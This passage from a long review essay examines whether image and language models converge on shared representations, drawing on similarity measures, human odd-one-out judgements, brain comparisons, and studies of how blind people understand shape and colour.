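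Among a million items, better language models were hardly closer to the image model when only the ten nearest neighbours counted, but the trend reappeared when the nearest 1% counted. Koepke and colleagues then repeated the original 1,024-item experiment with 55 language models, many of them newer. When ability was measured by four tests of reasoning and knowledge, the match stopped rising with ability. The line that fitted the older models predicted the newer ones' scores worse than guessing their average. The trend partly continued when ability was measured by two tests of language prediction and everyday understanding. The image models were the same throughout, so better ones might still raise the limit.

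Neighbour overlap can fall for reasons other than a difference between models. In another test, Koepke and colleagues paired each caption with up to twelve pictures. A picture's closest neighbours were then often other pictures with the same caption, while the caption's closest neighbours belonged to other items. The overlap for ten neighbours dropped from 0.119 to 0.012, although RSA and CKA hardly changed. They accept that this drop is a fault of the measure, and that neighbour overlap works best when each picture has exactly one caption.

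### What counts as local

Gröger and colleagues call the agreement that remains after their correction "local". Koepke and colleagues object that they measured it using each item's ten nearest neighbours among 1,024, or the nearest 1%, which mostly reflects broad categories. In their view, this measure captured the same coarse overlap as the global measure, on which agreement disappeared after the correction. They add that Gröger and colleagues used the original short captions, which leave out too much for any language model to match the pictures closely.

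The enlarged collections support Koepke and colleagues on the meaning of "local". Overlap between image models and language models held up less well than overlap between two image models, which suggests that image and language models don't really share small neighbourhoods. The results on global agreement conflict less than they seem to, because image and language models can share a good deal of their overall structure without sharing more of it as they get larger. Gröger and colleagues found that CKA no longer rose with model size after they corrected it. Koepke and colleagues applied the same shuffling correction and still found high CKA scores when the captions were detailed.

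The detailed captions came from an experiment on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. Koepke and colleagues had one of Google's Gemini models describe the photographs at different lengths, up to about 500 words. If image and language models differed only because captions omit things, their representations should have kept growing more alike as the descriptions got longer. They did at first, but the improvement stopped somewhere between 100 and 250 words.

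At that point, CKA between image models and language models was 83% to 92% of its level between two image models, while the equivalent figure for RSA was 51% to 58%. CKA is higher because it depends mainly on the largest differences between items. When Koepke and colleagues kept only the three main directions in each model's space, RSA was 0.75, and when they included all the directions, it fell to 0.55. Pairs of image models matched on the added directions, and so did pairs of language models, so those directions weren't noise. Each medium seems to produce a consistent arrangement of the details, but the two arrangements differ. Koepke and colleagues compare this to Uexküll's Umwelten, with pictures and text giving two worlds that only partly overlap.

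This account fits less well with the RSA results calculated separately within each ImageNet category. There, the match between image and language models was 77% to 85% of the level between image models, higher than for the collection as a whole, so the models do share some of the structure within categories. The levelling-off also doesn't prove that missing information is unimportant. A 500-word description still leaves out a lot, and the experiment represented each description by an average over its words, which may blur the details that longer descriptions add.

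The match between image models and language models also varies from picture to picture. In *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion*, Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues (2026) took four image models that had learned in different ways and rotated their representation spaces to line up as closely as possible. They then measured how far apart the four representations of each of the 1,024 Wikipedia pictures remained. The match with language models was up to twice as high for the pictures whose representations were most alike as for those whose representations differed most. The researchers haven't yet identified what the pictures with the most similar representations have in common. But if a picture can be interpreted in several ways, even models that all learn from images will represent it differently, and some of the mismatch between image and language models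 will not be caused by the difference in medium.

### Translating without a dictionary

Translation can succeed even where similarity structures differ, as it did for the four original mugs. Huh and colleagues cite research in which a linear rule, which only multiplies and adds, turned an image model's representations into a form that a language model could use to caption pictures and answer questions about them. But the researchers fitted the rule using pictures with known captions. If two networks have the same similarity structure, a program should be able to find a translation without any paired examples, as Goldstone and Rogosky's did when it matched concepts using only the distances within each system.

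Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, translate between text-embedding models. These networks turn each piece of text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The method uses embeddings from both models without any information about which ones stand for the same text. It relies on the requirement that an embedding translated into the other model's space and back should return to where it started.

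A translation can return every embedding unchanged after a round trip and still be wrong. For example, a rule could turn every "cat" into "dog" on the way out and every "dog" into "cat" on the way back. The translated embeddings must also fit the overall pattern of the other model's space, and the right translation will stand out only if the two patterns are similar and irregular enough. Two maps of Norway line up well in only one way because the country's outline is irregular, whereas two perfect circles line up at any rotation.

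Success at this is good evidence of shared structure, and it doesn't depend on choosing between RSA and CKA. But both networks learned from text, and Koepke and colleagues also found strong agreement between models that work with the same medium, so this success is much weaker evidence about learners with different senses.

Other researchers have matched pictures to words without paired examples. Koepke and colleagues point out that one such study used collections with only 100 categories, and argue that these methods don't extend to large, realistic collections. A program could match 100 categories using the coarse structure that image and language models are known to share, so matching them wouldn't contradict the drop in fine-grained overlap.

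### Shared attributes, different weights

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, offer an explanation for why networks would match on broad groups but not on details. They assume that a network represents a thing by adding up arrows for its attributes. A lemon's representation would be roughly the arrow for "yellow" plus the arrow for "fruit" and a few more. In their model, a thing has the same attributes in every network, but the directions of the arrows, the weight of each attribute and the random error can differ.

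If the arrows for different attributes are nearly at right angles, you can estimate how similar two things are by multiplying their weights on each attribute they share and adding the results. An image model might give "yellow" a weight of 0.8 and "fruit" a weight of 0.3, while a language model might give "yellow" 0.3 and "fruit" 0.8.

| Compared with a lemon | Shared attributes | Similarity in image model | Similarity in language model |
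|---|---|---|---|
| Another lemon | yellow, fruit | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Tennis ball | yellow | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| Orange | fruit | 0.09 | 0.64 |

Both models put the other lemon closest because it shares the most attributes, but they differ on the rest. Bangachev and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the arrows are close enough to right angles and the error is small, a thing's near neighbours are roughly those that share enough attributes with it, whatever the weights. The overall arrangement may still differ between models.

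They present this as an explanation of why Gröger and colleagues found agreement on neighbours but not on the overall arrangement. It might also explain what happens in larger collections. Among 15 million pictures there may be thousands of lemons with nearly all the same attributes. Which of them are closest depends on error and on small differences in the weights of those attributes, and these are the parts that vary between models.

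To test their account, Bangachev and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite a representation as a short list of active features. These lists often matched better across image and language models than the original representations did. Matches between language models and text-embedding models were also better for common words than for rare ones. The pattern suggested that error shrinks with the square root of a word's frequency, so a word four times as common would have about half the error. One would expect this if the networks were estimating something they share from limited data.

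Bangachev and colleagues give another reason why wide networks have higher CKA scores. A wide space has room for more nearly perpendicular directions, so the attributes interfere less with one another and the representations really do match better. But a real improvement should remain after the shuffling correction, and most of the rise in CKA did not. The two explanations could each account for part of the rise.

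Even if the account is correct, it doesn't explain why different networks would share a list of attributes. The ugly duckling theorem shows that whether two things count as similar depends on that list.

### From shared relations to a shared reality

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, object that a match between two models doesn't show what either of them represents. They rely on what Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem. Suppose pictures of dogs and pictures of horses in bad light put a network into the same state. The state might stand for dogs, with the horses as mistakes, or it might stand for anything that is either a dog or a badly lit horse. The correlation between pictures and states is the same in both cases. RSA, CKA and neighbour overlap compare only these correlations, so two networks that both confuse horses with dogs will match as well as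 two that never do.

Some philosophers answer Fodor by saying that a state's content depends on its function. A state stands for dogs if its job is to help the system deal with dogs, even if horses sometimes trigger it. Landau and Keren suggest researchers find out which later parts of a network use a state and how it contributes to success or failure at a task. They allow that training could give functions to a network's states, much as evolution gave functions to states in animals.

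They also point out that the Platonic hypothesis can be read more modestly, as the claim that networks come to share a statistical model of whatever produces their data. That claim doesn't require an answer to Fodor, but it isn't yet a claim about the structure of reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) likewise accepts that representations align but calls the Platonic interpretation "unmotivated". It objects that Huh and colleagues describe the end point as knowledge of the world's probabilities without explaining what it would mean for a network to know them.

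People chose what to photograph and what to mention in the captions, so even on the modest reading, a match between image models and language models could come from what people notice as well as from how the world is arranged.

Usama and Chang found that language models generally matched more closely on problems that few of them solved than on problems that most of them solved. One might expect the reverse if networks matched because they represented the world correctly. Usama and Chang gave 14 models 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. The average CKA between models was 0.897 for problems that no more than four of them solved, and 0.830 for problems that at least ten solved. Width can inflate this standard form of CKA, but neighbour overlap showed the same difference. Mathematics was the exception, as models matched more closely on the easier problems.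 Usama and Chang suggest that there are few correct ways to do arithmetic, whereas there may be many good ways to reason about everyday situations.

The researchers also tested whether the models used the information they shared. A simple program that had learned to predict one model's correct answers from its internal states could predict another's 66% of the time. But always giving the more common verdict would have been right 62.9% of the time, so the models shared little information. Removing it changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of their answers, depending on how the test was run.

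## Whether machines sort things as people do, and how far their data decide it

Two networks can match each other closely and still sort things quite differently from people. To compare machines with people, many researchers use the odd-one-out task, which both can do. A person sees three things and picks the one that fits least with the other two. In an example from *VICE* (2022), the three are a suit, a flamingo and a car. Anyone who picks the flamingo has in effect judged the suit and the car to be the most similar pair.

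Whether people pair two objects depends on the third. They pair a penguin with a flamingo when the third picture shows a car, but might not when it shows a seal. Researchers therefore measure how similar two objects are by how often people pair them across many third objects.

Most of this research uses THINGS, a collection of pictures of 1,854 everyday objects. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) used 1.45 million human choices, each among three of these objects. The number of choices collected has since grown to 4.7 million, from 12,340 people, according to *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025). That is still less than half a percent of the 1.06 billion possible sets of three.

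### From choices to dimensions

So small a sample is enough because a fairly simple model predicts people's choices well. The model gives each object a weight of zero or more on each of a few dozen dimensions. The similarity *s* of two objects is the sum, over all the dimensions, of one object's weight times the other's. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) sets out the formula for the chance that someone pairs objects *i* and *j* when the third object is *k*:

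*P*(*i* and *j*) = exp(*s*ᵢⱼ) / [exp(*s*ᵢⱼ) + exp(*s*ᵢₖ) + exp(*s*ⱼₖ)]

Here is an invented example with two dimensions.

| Object | Man-made | Brightly coloured |
|---|---|---|
| Suit | 1.5 | 0 |
| Car | 1 | 0.5 |
| Flamingo | 0 | 1 |

The suit and the car have a similarity of 1.5, the car and the flamingo 0.5, and the suit and the flamingo 0. The formula predicts that 63% of people will pick the flamingo as the odd one out, 23% the suit and 14% the car. If every weight for bright colour were twice as large, the suit would become the most common choice, at 57%. Which things go together depends on how much each feature counts, as we would expect from the ugly duckling theorem.

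A program learns the dimensions from the recorded choices, so nobody specifies them in advance. It starts with random weights and adjusts them until the formula predicts the choices as well as it can, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. Researchers then look at the objects with the highest weights on each dimension and name the dimension, for example "food-related" or "red".

With 66 dimensions, the formula correctly predicts 64% of human choices that the program didn't use for fitting, compared with 33% for guessing. People disagree too much for any method to predict more than about 67%.

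### What language models answer

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave the task to two models that are now several generations old. GPT-3.5, which accepts only text, received written descriptions of the objects, while Gemini Pro Vision received the pictures. Each model made about 4.7 million choices, and the researchers recovered 66 dimensions from each model's choices.

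People also use many of the models' dimensions, such as animals, food, technology and transport. To test how well the dimensions captured ordinary categories, Du and colleagues assigned each of 1,112 objects from 18 categories to the category whose average weights were closest to the object's own. This gave the right category for 83% of the objects with GPT-3.5's dimensions, 78% with Gemini's and 87% with people's, compared with about 10% for guessing. They also report a strong match between the models' dimensions and activity in brain areas that respond to faces, bodies and places.

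The dimensions found only in people were mostly about appearance, such as white, red, black, tubular and spherical. Those found only in the models included vegetables, headwear, livestock and frozen treats. GPT-3.5 made little use of colour, probably because it never saw the pictures and a short description of an object may not mention its colour. Gemini saw the pictures, and some of its dimensions reflected shape or colour, but it lacked several that people have.

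We can learn little from these results about learners whose experience differs from ours, because both models learned from an enormous amount of human writing. The way people write about animals and food is good evidence of how they would group them. A model trained on that writing might therefore predict the human answer without organising its own representations in the same way.

Du and colleagues have some evidence of such a gap between a model's choices and its internal representations. For two models whose internal states they could read, they measured similarity both from the model's choices and from the distances between its representations. For Qwen2-VL, which takes pictures and text, the similarities from its choices correlated with people's at 0.70, but those from its internal distances correlated at only 0.42. The two measures correlated with each other at 0.38. For Llama 3.1,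 a text model, the two measures were about equally close to people's, at 0.51 and 0.49, but correlated only moderately with each other, at 0.55.

*Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) estimated how people and models organise the same 30 items using several methods, including feature lists and choices among three words. The estimates for people agreed well across methods, but those for the language models of the time depended much more on the method. So a single odd-one-out score can't show that a language model has one stable, human-like similarity structure.

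### Appearance and meaning in image networks

In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) studied VGG-16, a network trained to classify the ImageNet photographs. The network can't take instructions, so they simulated its choices. For each set of three photographs, they found the pair with the most similar representations in the network and counted the third photograph as the odd one out. They did this 20 million times, using 24,102 photographs of the 1,854 objects.

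The simulated choices gave 70 dimensions, and reanalysing the human choices by the same method gave 68. Two raters, who didn't know which dimensions came from the network, judged whether each was mainly about meaning (such as food or technology), appearance (such as round or green), or a mixture. The human dimensions were mostly about meaning, while appearance and mixtures were much more common in the network's. Four other networks showed the same difference, though it was smaller in CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions.

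One possible explanation is that the instructions told people to judge the object and ignore the rest of the image. To check, the researchers gave 300 sets of three images to two new groups, one told to focus on the object and the other on the whole image. The two groups agreed with each other about as well as people in the object group agreed among themselves, so the instructions probably weren't responsible.

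Even dimensions with the same name could differ. One of the network's dimensions looked like "animals", but some animals had very low weights on it, while cages and wire mesh had high ones. A cage may help a network name the animal in a photograph, because the two often appear together. The network's "string" dimension included thin, curved objects that weren't string.

Mahner and colleagues then removed one dimension at a time to see which most influenced each choice. A person and the network often picked the same object because of different dimensions, which a test that only counted matching choices would not reveal. Similarly, the heat program and the photograph program gave the same answers about the four mugs from different information.

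People rely more on appearance than GPT-3.5 and Gemini do, but less than VGG-16. We'd expect this if the data shape the concepts, because people have both seen many things and heard others talk about them. But the networks also differ in design and training task, so the comparison can't show that data are the cause. Part of VGG-16's visual bias may also come from how the researchers measured it. They calculated its choices directly from its internal states, and for Qwen2-VL that method gave much less human-like results than asking the model to choose.

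### What 162 image networks have in common

VGG-16 differs from people, but it might also differ from other networks. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) looked for dimensions that many networks share. They reduced the similarity structure of each of 162 image models to 50 dimensions, then scored all 8,100 dimensions by how reliably they reappeared in the other models. On a scale from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (a perfect match in every other model), the highest score was 0.54. Even separate runs of the analysis on a single model typically match only to about 0.84.

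Volunteers then looked at the 64 pictures with the highest weights on each of about a thousand of these dimensions. They could see no common theme in 78% of the least shared dimensions, but in only 4% of the most shared. Of the most shared dimensions, 80% related to the kind of object shown. Models with more of the widely shared dimensions were also better at predicting human similarity judgements and the activity of a brain area that macaques use to recognise objects.

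This result partly supports the natural abstraction hypothesis, since the groupings that recur across networks tend to be ones that people recognise. But the dimensions unique to one model accounted for just as much of its similarity structure as the shared ones. A model can therefore have many human-like dimensions and still have an overall similarity structure quite different from people's.

No difference in training data, architecture, training task, size or performance explained which dimensions the models shared. Data could still matter, because nearly all of these models learned from photographs that people took of things people find interesting, and comparing them can't show what would happen with radically different pictures. Untrained networks scored close to zero, so the shared dimensions come from training.

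An earlier study, *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022), examined what makes a network's odd-one-out choices match people's. The network's size and architecture had almost no effect, while its training images and training task had a much larger effect. The networks represented food and animals well, but royal and sports-related objects badly. A crown and a throne look nothing alike, so a network trained only on photographs has little basis for connecting them.

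### Training networks on human judgements

Some of the mismatch is easy to correct. Muttenthaler and colleagues used one set of human judgements to find a linear rule for adjusting a network's representations. The adjusted representations also matched people much better on two other sets. This suggests that the networks had already learned many of the distinctions people make but weighted them differently, as in the example where doubling the weight of colour makes the suit the odd one out.

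*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) extended the approach. The researchers trained one model to imitate human judgements, then used it to adjust other image models. They also collected new human judgements at several levels of abstraction, because a network might tell two breeds of dog apart as people do without grouping dogs with other animals, or the reverse. The adjusted models matched human judgements better and did better on many ordinary image tasks.

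That improvement gives some reason to think the human weighting is useful as well as familiar, but it doesn't show that a network would arrive at the same weighting without human guidance.

### Photographs, satellite images and cells

The most direct way to test the effect of different experience is to train the same network on different images. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) trained three copies of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, from scratch. One copy learned from everyday photographs, including Instagram posts and street views, another from satellite images in which each pixel covers 60 centimetres of ground, and the third from microscope images of cells with glowing dyes. Each copy had 300 million adjustable weights and received 10 million images, without labels or captions.

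The researchers then compared the networks with recordings of brain activity from people looking at everyday photographs. Eight people had each seen up to 10,000 photographs in a scanner that tracks blood flow in the brain to show where activity occurs. Four others had seen 22,500 while sensors picked up the brain's magnetic fields, which show when activity occurs.

For each network, the researchers looked for a linear rule that predicts brain activity from the network's representation of the same picture, then tested the rule on other pictures. This is the translation test in one direction, from network to brain. They also checked whether the order of the network's layers matched the order of processing in the brain. In a good match, the early layers correspond to the areas that first receive signals from the eyes, and the later layers to areas farther along and to later activity.

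All three networks became more brain-like on all three measures as they trained. The satellite and cell networks partly matched the early visual areas, which Raugel and colleagues attribute to simple statistical features that different kinds of image share. For example, coastlines, cell membranes and the rims of mugs all appear as edges, so representing edges is useful to a network trained on any of these kinds of image.

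The network trained on everyday photographs ended with the best match on every measure. Its advantage appeared in most of the brain regions examined, including the first visual area and part of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Since the networks had the same design, size and amount of training data, the kind of image they were trained on is the most likely cause.

Raugel and colleagues also followed a much larger DINOv3 network, trained on 1.7 billion everyday photographs. During training, the average correlation between predicted and actual brain activity rose from 0.03 to 0.09, and the correlation in the best-predicted spot reached 0.45. Brain recordings are noisy, so even a perfect model of the brain would score well below 1. The network came to match early visual areas quickly but needed far more training to match prefrontal areas. Similar experience may therefore matter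 most for the more abstract stages of processing.

Size had a smaller effect, with the average correlation rising from 0.096 to 0.107 as the networks grew about fiftyfold. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025), a review of 25 brain studies of language models, describes one in which the apparent advantage of larger models shrank or reversed once the researchers allowed for the length of the models' lists of numbers. The same problem could affect the size comparison here, but not the comparison of satellite images, cells and photographs, because those three networks were the same size.

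A more serious limit is that the experiment used everyday photographs for every comparison with the brain. The satellite network had to represent dogs and mugs although it had never seen anything like them. Its low score could mean that it had formed a different but effective set of concepts, or that it represented unfamiliar pictures badly. A person who had never looked through a microscope might represent cells equally badly. It would help to show satellite images to people who analyse them for a living, and see whether the satellite network matched those people best.

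Raugel and colleagues list other limits. They tested only one family of networks, whose layers are hierarchical by design. Their brain recordings all came from adults and combine the activity of many cells. They also trained only one network of this size on each kind of image, so the random starting weights could account for some of the difference, although they are less likely to explain an advantage on all three measures.

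By comparison, people's brains closely resemble one another. In *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026) translated one person's visual brain responses into another's without using any pictures that both had seen. They could then identify the right picture out of 515 in 78% of attempts.

### One child's view

Training on ten million photographs is very different from a child's experience. In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera worn on one child's head between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The network learned to match what was in view with what adults were saying at the time. Given a word such as "ball" and four frames from the child's videos, it picked the right frame 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. With clean photographs of objects that were not in the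 training video, its accuracy fell to 35%.

Later work suggests that the pictures alone provide much of the structure. Also in 2024, Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake trained networks on about 200 hours of one child's video, without any words. The best networks did, on average, about 70% as well as a strong network trained on ImageNet. In 2025, Xueyi Ke and colleagues examined Vong's network and found units that responded to kinds of objects it had never learned words for.

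López-Cardona and colleagues describe a similar result for language. Models trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child, matched brain activity almost as well as models trained on billions.

These studies show that a learner can acquire some human categories from a small amount of human-like data, but not that the categories would emerge whatever the data. Although the network couldn't move or touch anything, the child had decided where to look and what to pick up, so the video reflected a human body and human interests.

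### Geometry without lessons

Some concepts may depend less on what a learner sees. Many psychologists think that people are born with a grasp of basic geometry. A 2006 study of the Mundurucu, an indigenous people of the Amazon, supports this view. Many Mundurucu have had little or no schooling. The researchers showed them sets of six pictures, five of which had a geometric property that the sixth lacked, such as symmetry or having four sides. The test covered 43 concepts, and both adults and children did better than chance on 39 of them.

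In *Alignment of CNN and Human Judgments of Geometric and Topological Concepts*, Upadhyay, Marupudi and colleagues (2025) gave the same test to five image networks trained on ImageNet. They took a network's choice of the odd one out to be the picture whose representation was, on average, least similar to those of the other five. The networks got between 29% and 40% right, compared with 17% for guessing, although none had trained on geometry.

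The best network, ResNet-18, found the odd picture for six of the eight concepts from Euclidean geometry but only one of the eight that involved transformations, such as rotation. People also find the Euclidean concepts easier. The Mundurucu, for example, scored 84% on them and 35% on transformations. Across seven groups of concepts, one network's pattern of strengths and weaknesses correlated at 0.81 with that of American and other Western children aged three to six, though such figures are rough with only seven groups and a handful of puzzles in each.

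Upadhyay and colleagues say the networks did far worse than people overall, but the scores they give can't be compared directly. The networks' 40% is the share of puzzles they solved. The 90.7% for the Mundurucu and 62.8% for the young children are exactly 39 and 27 out of 43, the numbers of concepts on which each group beat chance. The results for separate groups of concepts still suggest that people did better.

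The networks probably fail with transformations because of how they were trained. Researchers often train image networks on altered copies of the same photograph so that they learn to recognise a dog whichever way it faces. This training encourages a network to ignore orientation, which someone has to notice to solve the rotation puzzles. In ResNet-18, the earlier layers did better than the later ones on these concepts, which suggests that the network discarded the information as it processed the picture. The training goal seems to have removed a concept that the pictures could have supported.

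Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that visual experience could teach at least some geometric concepts, so infants might not need to be born with them. The results support this only in part, because the networks failed at many of the concepts and didn't learn everything from experience. Their design already treats a shape in one part of a picture much like the same shape elsewhere. Making the networks deeper didn't reliably help. ResNet-18, which has 18 layers, scored slightly higher than a version with 152. Two vision transformers, which have a different design, scored 48% and 50% in early tests.

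### Models of molecules and materials

Everyday photographs and sentences reflect many human choices about what to record. Scientific data reflect fewer, though people still decide which substances to study. In December 2025, Sathya Edamadaka and colleagues published *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, which compared nearly sixty models that predict the behaviour of molecules, materials and proteins. Some of the models read a molecule as a string of letters, others as a network of atoms and bonds, and others as positions in three-dimensional space.

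Despite these different inputs, the models represented many of the same substances in similar ways. Models that predict the forces between atoms also became more alike as they became more accurate. The forces don't depend on how anyone writes a molecule down, so this growing similarity is better evidence of the world's influence than agreement between models that have all read human descriptions of dogs.

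The pattern depended on how familiar the input was. For structures like those in their training data, the accurate models had similar representations, while the weak ones differed both from them and from each other. For very different structures, nearly all the models became alike because their representations contained little information about the structure. Similarly, two people who know nothing about wine may sort a cellar identically, into red and white, because they can't draw the finer distinctions an expert would. Usama and Chang's language models also matched more closely on the problems that few of them could solve.

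Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that today's scientific models are limited by their training data and design, and haven't yet learned a universal description of matter. Their result also means that agreement between learners is stronger evidence of a shared understanding of the world when the learners can predict it accurately.

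## Concepts learned without the relevant sense

In the 1690s the Dublin lawyer William Molyneux asked John Locke whether a man born blind, who had learned to tell a metal cube from a metal sphere by touch, could tell which was which by sight if he gained his vision, before touching them. Empiricists, who think our ideas come from sensory experience, have traditionally answered no, according to *Multimodal theories of recognition and their relation to Molyneux's question* (Altieri, 2015). Gottfried Leibniz thought the man could work it out if someone told him that the two objects were the cube and the sphere, because a cube has corners and a sphere doesn't.

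The blind man in Molyneux's problem already has concepts of a cube and a sphere from touch, so the question is whether he could recognise them by sight without practice. Colour is a harder case, because a blind person can't perceive it through any other sense. Language models trained only on text are a harder case still, because they have no senses.

### Newly sighted patients

Richard Held, Yuri Ostrovsky and colleagues tried to answer Molyneux's question by experiment in 2011. Suitable patients are rare, because doctors in rich countries usually find and treat curable blindness in infancy. The researchers found five, aged 8 to 17, through Project Prakash, which locates and treats blind children in India. Four had cataracts and one had clouded corneas, and none could make out shapes before surgery.

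Within two days of surgery on the first eye, each patient did a matching task with 20 pairs of simple solid shapes from a children's set. The patient felt or saw one shape, then had to pick it out from a pair. Patients were right 98% of the time when they felt the shape and chose by touch, and 92% of the time when they saw it and chose by sight. When they felt the shape but had to choose by sight, they were right only 58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

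If all five did the full set, 58% is 58 correct trials out of 100. Someone guessing would do at least that well about one time in fifteen, so the result doesn't rule out a little immediate transfer between the senses. The researchers tested three of the patients again with new shapes, two of them within a week and the third after nearly five months. All three did much better than chance, without any training.

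Schwenkler (2012), in *On the matching of seen and felt shape by newly sighted subjects*, objects that the patients may not have seen the shapes well enough for a fair test. They could match one seen shape to another, but perhaps only by comparing simple features such as the number of lines, as *Obstacles to Testing Molyneux’s Question Empirically* explains. Simpler shapes would be easier to see, but *Investigating what felt shapes look like* points out that the less a task demands of the patients' sight, the more easily they can reason their way to the answer, as Leibniz suggested, without recognising the shape.

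The experiment leaves Molyneux's own question partly open, but it shows that a few days of ordinary life can be enough to learn to translate between touch and sight, at least for simple shapes. During those days the patients saw and touched the same things, which gave them paired examples. Held and colleagues say it is unknown whether the patients could have learned from separate experience of each sense, as programs that translate between text-embedding models learn without paired texts.

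### How animals look

Locke thought no amount of explanation would give a blind person an understanding of colour. A blind person who learned that marigolds are yellow might think "yellow" was the word for their texture. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, tested what people born blind know about how animals look. They gave 20 blind and 20 sighted adults cards with the names of 30 animals, in Braille or print, and asked them to sort the cards into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. They used how often each group put two animals in the same pile to measure how similar that group considered them.

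| | Shape | Texture | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between blind and sighted groups | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| Average correlation of one sighted person with the sighted group | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Average correlation of one blind person with the sighted group | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| How far sighted people described their piles in the same words (0 to 1) | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.47 |

The difference between a typical blind person and a typical sighted person was small enough to be due to chance for shape, but very large for colour. Sighted people made piles of white animals, pink animals, black-and-white animals and so on, but blind participants did not group the animals this way.

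Even for shape and texture, blind and sighted participants agreed more about broad groups of animals than about the animals within them. Both kept birds, sea animals and four-legged land animals apart, but only the sighted participants separated gorillas, pandas and sloths from pigs and sheep by shape. When asked whether particular animals had skin, scales, feathers or fur, 30% of the blind participants said that elephants have fur, and half said that hippos do. Image models and language models also agree more about broad groups than about fine distinctions.

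### Being told and working it out

A blind person could learn how an animal looks from what sighted people say, such as "elephants are grey", or work it out from the kind of animal it is. For example, anyone who knows that robins are birds can infer that they have feathers and wings.

Kim and colleagues found that blind and sighted people agreed most about animals' shape, the feature that was hardest to put into words, and least about their colour, which was the easiest. This is the reverse of what we would expect if blind people relied mainly on descriptions. An animal's kind is a good guide to its shape but a poor one to its colour, since polar bears, swans and sheep are all white. The researchers concluded that blind people learn about appearance mostly by inference.

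The blind participants' mistakes also suggest that they infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. When asked which of a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich has the most different shape, 65% of the sighted participants chose the parrot, while 63% of the blind ones chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Inference can also be more accurate than sight. Sharks have scales, as one would expect of a fish, but the scales are too fine to see easily. 55% of the blind participants said that sharks have scales, compared with 20% of the sighted ones.

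However, people can leave a feature unmentioned even when it is easy to describe. Sighted people have little reason to tell each other that swans are white. Kim and colleagues considered whether people talk less about animals' colours but knew of no evidence that they do. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) address this point in a published reply, *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition of typical animal colors*. If its title is right, blind people could rely on descriptions and still know little about animals' colours, because those descriptions leave them out.

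This weakens the argument from colour but not the argument from the giraffe, since it is hard to think of a description that would lead someone to choose it. Inference also needs testimony to start from. Someone has to tell a blind child that an ostrich is a bird, or describe it well enough for the child to guess.

### Why a banana is yellow

Colour knowledge includes more than which things have which colour. A second study by Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021), separated knowledge of these facts from knowledge of the reasons for them. Its experiments included 20 people born blind and 19 sighted people (Barratt, 2021, *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly*).

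Blind and sighted participants named a common colour for each of 54 objects. Only half of the blind participants said that bananas are yellow, compared with nearly all the sighted ones. But both groups expected two strawberries or two stop signs to be the same colour, and thought two books were less likely to match. They made the same distinctions when asked to imagine an island with its own gems and household devices. Both groups used the kind of object and the purpose of its colour to judge whether another object of that kind would be the same colour.

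The groups also gave similar explanations. About a third of each group said that natural things just are the colour they are, and about as many described a process, such as photosynthesis making plants green. For objects whose colour has a function, about half of each group cited convention and a quarter cited visibility.

Marina Bedny, the senior researcher, concluded in the National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can’t See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021) that talking to people conveys a deep understanding of colour better than it conveys arbitrary facts, which is nearly the opposite of what Locke expected. A reason for an object's colour applies to many objects at once, but people have to learn the colours of bananas and plums separately.

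Blind people also know that red is closer to orange than to green and that colours form a circle, according to the *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts. The review suggests that for a blind person colour is itself an abstract concept. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) found in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* that people who lost their sight early also think red is heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do.

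People can know an object's colour without relying on it, however. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an earlier study in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruit and vegetables accurately but didn't use colour to sort them into groups. In terms of the ugly duckling theorem, they had the feature but gave it little weight. They can pick out the same things under the name "tomato" as a sighted person, but their similarity structure is different, so whether they have the same concept of a tomato depends on the test.

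### Colours and compass points in text

In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues studied language models trained only on text. They compared the similarities between the models' representations of colour words with a standard map of colours, in which distance represents how different two colours look to people. The two matched better than chance, so a model can apparently learn from text alone that red is closer to orange than to blue.

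In 2022, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick asked how easily a text-only model could connect words such as "left" or "north" to a world. They described small grids in text, labelled a few positions with these words, and asked the model to label other positions. The largest model, a version of GPT-3, could often do this for words that weren't in the examples.

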